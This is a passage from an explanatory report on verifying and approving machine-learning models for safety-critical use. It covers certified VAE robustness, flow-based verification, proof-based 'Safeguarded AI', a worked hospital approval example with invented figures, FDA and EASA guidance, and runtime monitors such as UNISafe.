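The table gives the average squared error per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

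| Images and largest change per pixel | Training | Error on unchanged images | Certified worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.1426 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 |

The certified errors after ordinary training are large partly because the bound is loose. On the photographs, the strongest attack that Xu and colleagues tried raised the ordinary VAE's error to 0.080, well below the certified 0.210. For the CIVET model, the strongest attack reached 0.012 and the certified error was 0.015, so the bound is nearly tight.

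Another experiment used a VAE that predicts the radio channel between a base station and a phone. With interference of up to 25% of the average signal amplitude, the certified error fell from about 170% of the signal's energy to 4%, while the error without interference rose from 1.7% to 2.6%. The networks in these experiments were small, and training on the photographs took 296 minutes instead of 45.

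The certificate measures stability and is only weak evidence of fit. A decoder that returned the same flat grey for every photograph would have an error of about 0.06 under any attack, a much better certificate than the ordinary VAE's. CIVET's 0.015 is lower still, so its model does use the input. But the reconstruction error doesn't depend on the prior, so a model with this certificate could still generate nonsense from draws of z or give floods the wrong probability. The certificate also covers only small changes to the inputs that someone has certified, so it doesn't extend to a new kind of patient.

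### Proofs about likely inputs

A verifier that checks a classifier on all possible images may report a failure on an image that no camera would ever produce, because most possible images look like random noise. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) restricts the search to inputs to which a normalizing flow assigns high probability density.

The flow uses layers that split the variables into two parts, leave the first unchanged, and add to the second an amount that a small network computes from the first. The network is piecewise linear, so the whole flow is too. This lets solvers such as Marabou analyze the flow by splitting the problem into cases in which every condition is linear.

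These layers also scale volume by the same factor everywhere, so the densest region of the data comes from the densest region of the flow's starting distribution. If the starting distribution is Laplace, with density that falls exponentially with the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, that region is a diamond that linear conditions describe exactly. The solver can search the diamond, pass each point through the flow and then the classifier, and either prove a property or return a counterexample.

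Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. When they searched for digits that a classifier recognised with too little confidence, the ordinary search returned static, while the restricted search returned images that looked like digits. Proving that a property always holds was harder. As they enlarged the region, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a case that another verifier, ERAN, proved in 20 milliseconds. ERAN uses approximations similar to interval arithmetic, so it can prove some properties quickly but can't return counterexamples. These proofs covered only part of the densest 1% region.

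Even that region contained strange images. In 100 dimensions, the diamond that holds 1% of a Laplace distribution's probability extends about 78 units along each axis, while the largest coordinate of a random draw is typically about 5. The diamond's corners therefore have a high density under the Laplace formula but lie far from anything the flow was trained on, and solvers tend to return such corners. Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing a starting distribution concentrated nearer the centre, but they still describe calibrating these regions as an open challenge.

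Errors in the flow also cause errors in the scope of the proof. For the thin-tailed river model, the densest region with 99.9% of the model's probability ends at exactly 6 metres. A proof that a floodgate controller works throughout this region would appear to cover 99.9% of years, but it would actually cover about 99% and exclude every flood.

### Proofs relative to a model of the world

Whether it is safe to act on a network's output depends on the consequences, so a proof of safety must include a description of the world. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out such an approach for a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Domain experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the environment and a specification of what counts as safe. A specification might limit the probability that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had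 done nothing. Teams of people audit the model, and an AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. A small, formally verified program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

Dalrymple argues for this approach because a proof, unlike a finite set of tests, can cover an infinite family of conditions. A proof avoids the sampling limits described earlier because the information about untested conditions comes from the model rather than from the test results.

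A proved guarantee is only as reliable as the model it assumes. Suppose a floodgate controller fails only when the river passes 6 metres. If an engineer uses a thin-tailed model of river height that makes such levels seem a hundred times rarer than they are, a valid proof can give a failure rate a hundred times lower than the real one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, warns that systems can fail when the assumptions behind such guarantees do not hold in practice.

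The model may also leave out something important. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the model must describe how people behave as well as the physical world. For example, a barrier may encourage people to build houses behind it, so that a rare failure does more harm than the model predicts. CIVET and VeriFlow prove narrow properties of small networks across sets of inputs, so Worden's claim that nobody can prove a general property of a neural network across a set of inputs is too strong.

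One reply to the objection is that a written model is much easier to criticise than a trained network. A hydrologist can see the assumption that floods are a hundred times rarer than a bell curve implies and ask for the evidence. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust increasingly rests on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore aims for tools that help people find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. But people can find only the errors they know enough to recognise, and perhaps no hydrologist knows how often ice jams will occur.

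Dalrymple also wants models that can leave some probabilities open instead of committing to a single distribution. A proof then has to hold for every value in a range. The town's engineers, for example, could allow any annual flood probability in the range they derived earlier, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Ice jams could put the true rate outside that range, but widening a range can make a proof impossible. The hospital's drug helps patients with form A of the illness but harms those with form B. If the model allows any share of patients, up to 100%, to have form B, nobody can prove that the drug does more good than harm, and patients with form A go untreated. Workshop participants raised the same concern, that allowing for exaggerated worst cases can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

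Both versions of the thesis add monitoring during use, which compares incoming data with the model. The original also includes a backup controller with stronger guarantees, which takes over if the main one fails verification. Monitoring works well when discrepancies are frequent, as with the faulty laboratory machine. But the thin-tailed river model is almost exactly right in ordinary years, so monitoring would give no clear warning before the flood. *Science of Safe AI* notes another limitation, that the correct answer is often unavailable while a system is running.

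The objection has less force when people can describe the environment almost completely. Dalrymple recommends starting with applications that, in principle, scientists already understand and can predict. The 2026 version begins with cybersecurity. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a formally verified operating system core, as one of the components that withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. A microkernel runs on hardware that engineers designed and documented, so a model of its environment can be far more accurate than a model of a river.

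The programme has also moved £18 million from machine-learning capabilities to tools for modelling and proof. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that many of the capabilities it had planned to fund now seemed likely to arrive without its help. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, most of the remaining work will be in checking the models. For subjects with uncertain causes, such as weather, climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent flood model would let the town confirm that its estimate follows from the assumed rainfall, but the town would still need evidence about the rain.

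## How to decide whether a model is fit for use

Each test and proof so far concerns one property of a model, but the person approving the model has to give a single answer. Averaging the results would be a mistake, because a good likelihood score can't make up for a wrong probability in the one case where an error would kill people. The decision that the model informs determines which properties matter and how good each has to be.

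### Setting the tolerance before testing

A hypothetical hospital keeps every emergency patient overnight for observation and wants to send some home sooner. It has trained a model that infers a latent variable z from a patient's first measurements. From z, the model predicts how the measurements will change over the next 24 hours, including the probability of a dangerous deterioration.

The staff first assign a cost to each type of error. Keeping a patient who could have gone home costs 2,000. Sending home a patient who then deteriorates costs 7 million, because many of these patients would die. That is the cost of 3,500 unnecessary nights, so a patient should go home only if the probability of deterioration is below 1 in 3,500. The model therefore has to be accurate about small probabilities. A very ill patient stays whether the model gives a 20% or a 40% chance of deterioration, so that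 difference doesn't affect the decision.

A severe failure occurs when a patient deteriorates after the model gave a probability of deterioration below 1 in 3,500. Even a perfect model will have a few severe failures, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The hospital expects to send 70% of patients home, which saves 1,400 per patient on average. If severe failures occurred in 1 patient in 5,000, the harm would cancel this saving. The hospital sets its tolerance at 1 in 10,000 to keep at least half the saving.

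The staff should write down these figures before anyone runs a test, along with the confidence level and the groups they will examine separately. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results can pick a tolerance that the model meets. Under the zero-failure rule, 30,000 independent records without a severe failure would support a severe failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The hospital has 50,000 records, one for each patient in its most recent year, and it knows what happened to all of them because everyone stayed overnight. With that many records, the model could pass with one severe failure but not with two. A model with a true severe failure rate of 1 in 50,000 would pass 74% of the time.

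The staff also need to agree on which failed checks should block approval and which should only prompt a closer look. Even a perfect model has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent checks if each has a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Reading the results together

The hospital chose to examine children separately, because their normal heart rates and blood pressures differ from those of adults. These are its (invented) results:

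| Check | Requirement | 48,000 adults | 2,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | Above the bell-curve baseline | 4 nats above | 1 nat above |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 88% to 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Drop in log-likelihood when patients swap z | At least 0.5 nats | 3.1 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Severe failures | 95% bound of at most 1 in 10,000 | None (bound 6.25 in 100,000) | None (bound 1.5 in 1,000) |

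The bound on the failure rate for all 50,000 patients is 6 in 100,000, which is within the tolerance. But children are only 4% of patients, so the overall rate could stay within that bound even if every failure involved a child. The bound from children's records alone is 1.5 in 1,000, which is 15 times the tolerance.

The test found no failures among children, but the model's success with 48,000 adults isn't good evidence that it works for children, because it treats the two groups differently. In the swap test, exchanging one child's z for another's changes almost nothing, so z has collapsed for children and the model makes nearly the same forecast for all of them.

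Suppose the forecast for each child is the children's average risk, 1 in 5,000. This is below 1 in 3,500, so every child goes home, including the 5% who carry nearly all of the risk and whose individual risk is 1 in 250. The failure rate is twice the tolerance. Yet a set of 2,000 records would contain no failures 67% of the time, and the intervals would have perfect coverage.

It is safer to approve the model only for groups in which it passes every required check than to decide by counting passes. Six of the eight results in the table are passes, so counting them might well lead to approval.

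### What to do about the children

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists five possible responses when the evidence for a model falls short. The developer can combine the model with other evidence, test more rigorously or add data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the intended use. The hospital could take most of these steps.

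The team would have to retrain the model, since more test data would not repair the collapse. They would then have to test it on new children, because the 2,000 records used to find the fault are no longer an independent test. Collecting 30,000 new records would take this hospital 15 years, or 15 hospitals of the same size one year.

A doctor could review every child whom the model would send home. To bring 1.5 in 1,000 down to the tolerance, the doctor would have to catch 93% of the cases that the model misses. A doctor who has just read "low risk" on a screen may look less carefully, which is one reason to follow the FDA's advice and evaluate the doctor and the model as a team. If the model has collapsed, the doctor would also get almost no help from it in finding those cases.

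A simpler model might be a points score based on a few measurements. It has no latent variable to collapse, and a doctor can check it by hand. But the hospital doesn't have enough children's records to test either model, so approving the score would depend on evidence from elsewhere.

The best choice here is to use the model only for adults, whose records support a bound within the tolerance, and to keep children overnight as before. The hospital can't get such a bound for every group of adults, because each group would need 30,000 records and there are only 48,000 in total. If 300 of the adults have transplanted kidneys and the model fails severely on none of them, the bound on its severe failure rate for that group is still 1%. The staff therefore have to choose on medical grounds which groups to exclude. They can run collapse tests on small groups, because those tests need far fewer records,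 but for most groups the only evidence on severe failures will be an average across groups.

If the swap test had failed for adults too, or if two adults had been severe failures, the hospital should have rejected the model.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's process has seven steps and begins much as the hospital did. The developer states the question, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk, then plans the tests, runs them, documents the results and judges whether the model is adequate. Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be.

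One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the hospital's case. A model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can skip 24 hours of inpatient monitoring for a life-threatening reaction, and the FDA rates this risk as high. In another example, a model checks how full vials of a drug are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. The model has less influence there, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

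High-risk models need stricter acceptance criteria, but the FDA doesn't say how strict. It wants test data that are independent of the training data, for example from a different trial or health system, and confidence intervals for all performance estimates. This guidance is not binding and covers evidence about drugs, not hospital care in general. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in February 2026.

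In its March 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps machine learning out of the most critical functions for now. For other functions, applicants who need a failure probability for a safety assessment should estimate it conservatively. EASA asks for safety margins because generalisation bounds hold only on average over inputs. It also suggests identifying the operating conditions in which errors are unusually high, which might help an analyst find a group like the hospital's children.

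Applicants must also define an operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes it as the operating conditions under which the component must work as expected. EASA requires applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of this domain, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). For records with dozens of measurements, complete coverage can't mean testing every combination of values.

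Binding rules are still being prepared. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft that extends its guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may not be present. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) explained that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how heavily people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its outputs, but merely having a human "in the loop" is not enough.

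*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that AI regulation demands safety without providing a way to measure it. The EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention all expect developers to show that their systems are acceptably safe, but none states what failure rate is acceptable or how to verify it. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

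Levy and Perl propose that an authority should set the tolerated failure probability and the range of inputs, and that a statistical test should then certify the system. Setting the tolerated probability publicly is a good idea because it separates the value judgement from the measurement and makes someone answerable for that judgement. Their test, RoMA, is less convincing. It makes small random changes to an input, records the network's confidence in the highest-ranked wrong answer after each change, and uses a normal distribution to calculate how often that confidence would cross a failure threshold.

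For a failure as rare as one in a billion, the result would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, as with the river's floods. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores are not always normally distributed. Like CIVET's certificates, RoMA measures stability rather than fit. The hospital's model would look very stable for children because it hardly responds to their measurements.

### Understanding the model or counting its failures

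Engineers can't confirm aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate by flying, because that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one aircraft. They rely instead on knowing how the system works. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this the dependability perspective. It requires the people who build and assess a critical system to understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.

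The best argument for this view is that understanding how a model works gives reasons to expect safe behaviour in untested conditions, whereas a failure count is informative only if future conditions resemble the test. For example, the children's record showed no failures, and someone found the fault only by looking at how the model produced its forecasts.

Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard that people do understand. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which needs only a simple sensor and a model of how vehicles move. The hospital's guard could be a rule that keeps every patient with dangerously low blood pressure, whatever the model predicts.

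Simple guards can be disruptive. For example, a car that brakes hard for a cardboard box may be hit from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest an intermediate safety system, built differently from the main one, that would notice an unidentified object early and change lanes, so the emergency brake would be needed less often.

Extra layers help more if they fail independently. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one system's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both fail together once in 10 million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the benefit of using diverse systems is hard to estimate in any particular case.

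Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from a safety target for the whole system and work out how often each component can be allowed to fail. For a classifier, they then estimate the probability that it misclassifies a random input, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in use. They argue that every practical application has an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that failures stay below that level. They say engineers already use this statistical approach to test conventional software.

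The strongest argument for the statistical side is that rejecting a model can also lead to deaths. Dong and colleagues cite a principle that a new system should be at least as safe as the people or the conventional system it replaces. A second hospital, for example, might have too few beds, and its doctors might already send most patients home and make a fatal misjudgement with 1 patient in 2,000, or 24 of every 48,000 adults. If its patients resemble those in the test, the model's bound allows at most 3. Waiting until somebody fully understands the network would mean accepting the other 21 deaths each year.

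But the estimate depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a model fails for 1 in 100,000 ordinary patients and 1 in 1,000 frail ones. If 5% of patients are frail, the overall failure rate is about 6 in 100,000. If that share doubles, the rate rises to about 11 in 100,000 and exceeds the hospital's tolerance, even though the model hasn't changed. The mix of inputs is also a probability distribution, and for records with many measurements it is as hard to learn as the one the model is meant to represent.

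The tolerance largely determines how much each argument can support. The hospital can collect enough evidence for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 within a year, but no feasible amount of testing will be enough for 1 in a billion. A system that must be that reliable needs either a component or a guard that people understand. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives, and the hospital can combine them by using the failure count to justify the model for adults and adding the blood-pressure rule as a guard.

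### Monitors and fallbacks

Approval covers only patients like those in the test, so the hospital needs an alarm that flags unfamiliar patients and a safe fallback for them. EASA asks for both in aviation, and warns that detecting unfamiliar inputs is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. The hospital has an easy fallback, because a flagged patient can stay overnight. An alarm that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary patients gives up only about 1% of the savings. The hospital can therefore use an alarm that would be too sensitive for a car that brakes at every false alarm.

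Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy built such protection for robots in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their robots use a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how each action will change it. A safety filter uses these predictions to check every proposed action and takes over if it predicts a failure.

The predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one simulation, the training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area, and the model predicted that a car there would jump to a safe place. The improved filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a danger to avoid. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold so that familiar situations rarely exceed it.

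In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives percentages from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known dangers only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Variant using a normalizing flow's density | 66 | 24 | 10 | 28 |
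| Variant counting all uncertainty, including random noise | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode the robot five times as often as the simpler filter. The variant that counted all uncertainty had slightly fewer failures, which could be due to chance, and left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked over a Jenga tower. Fewer ended in collapse with UNISafe than with the simpler filter.

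A 20% failure rate is still 2,000 times the hospital's tolerance. The conformal threshold limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues state that they can't guarantee zero failures. UNISafe's fallback actions also come from the learned world model, so UNISafe isn't the kind of guard Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind. An overnight stay, by contrast, protects the patient even if the hospital's model is completely wrong.

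In the simulated car, the alarm's inputs also mattered. When the alarm used only a flow's density for the predicted latent state, the filter recognised 56% of unsafe states, because predictions about unfamiliar situations often resembled familiar ones. Including the action raised this to 87%, and an alarm based on disagreement between networks raised it to 95%. The hospital's alarm should likewise use the patient's raw measurements as well as z.

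### Retesting after drift or retraining

The FDA recommends deciding in advance how often to check a model in use and what should trigger a retest. Severe failures are too rare to be a good trigger on their own. At the tolerated rate, the hospital would have about five a year among its 48,000 adults. A rule that calls for a retest after three in a year would have an 86% chance of being triggered at that rate, but only after three patients had come to harm. The hospital would also have to call patients the next day, or it might never learn about those who deteriorated at home.

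Changes in the model's ordinary output show up sooner. The hospital sees 4,000 adults a month, so a rise from 70% to 74% in the share sent home is more than five standard errors and almost certainly not chance. The cause might only be a mild flu going round, but the staff can find out before anyone is harmed. They should also rerun the collapse tests, since a change in the patients can leave a latent variable useless for a group that it used to describe well.

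Retraining creates a new model, so the old model's failure-free record doesn't carry over. The hospital can keep using the old model while running the new one without acting on its forecasts. Collecting 30,000 new adult records takes seven and a half months. If the old model has already failed a retest, adults go back to staying overnight in the meantime.
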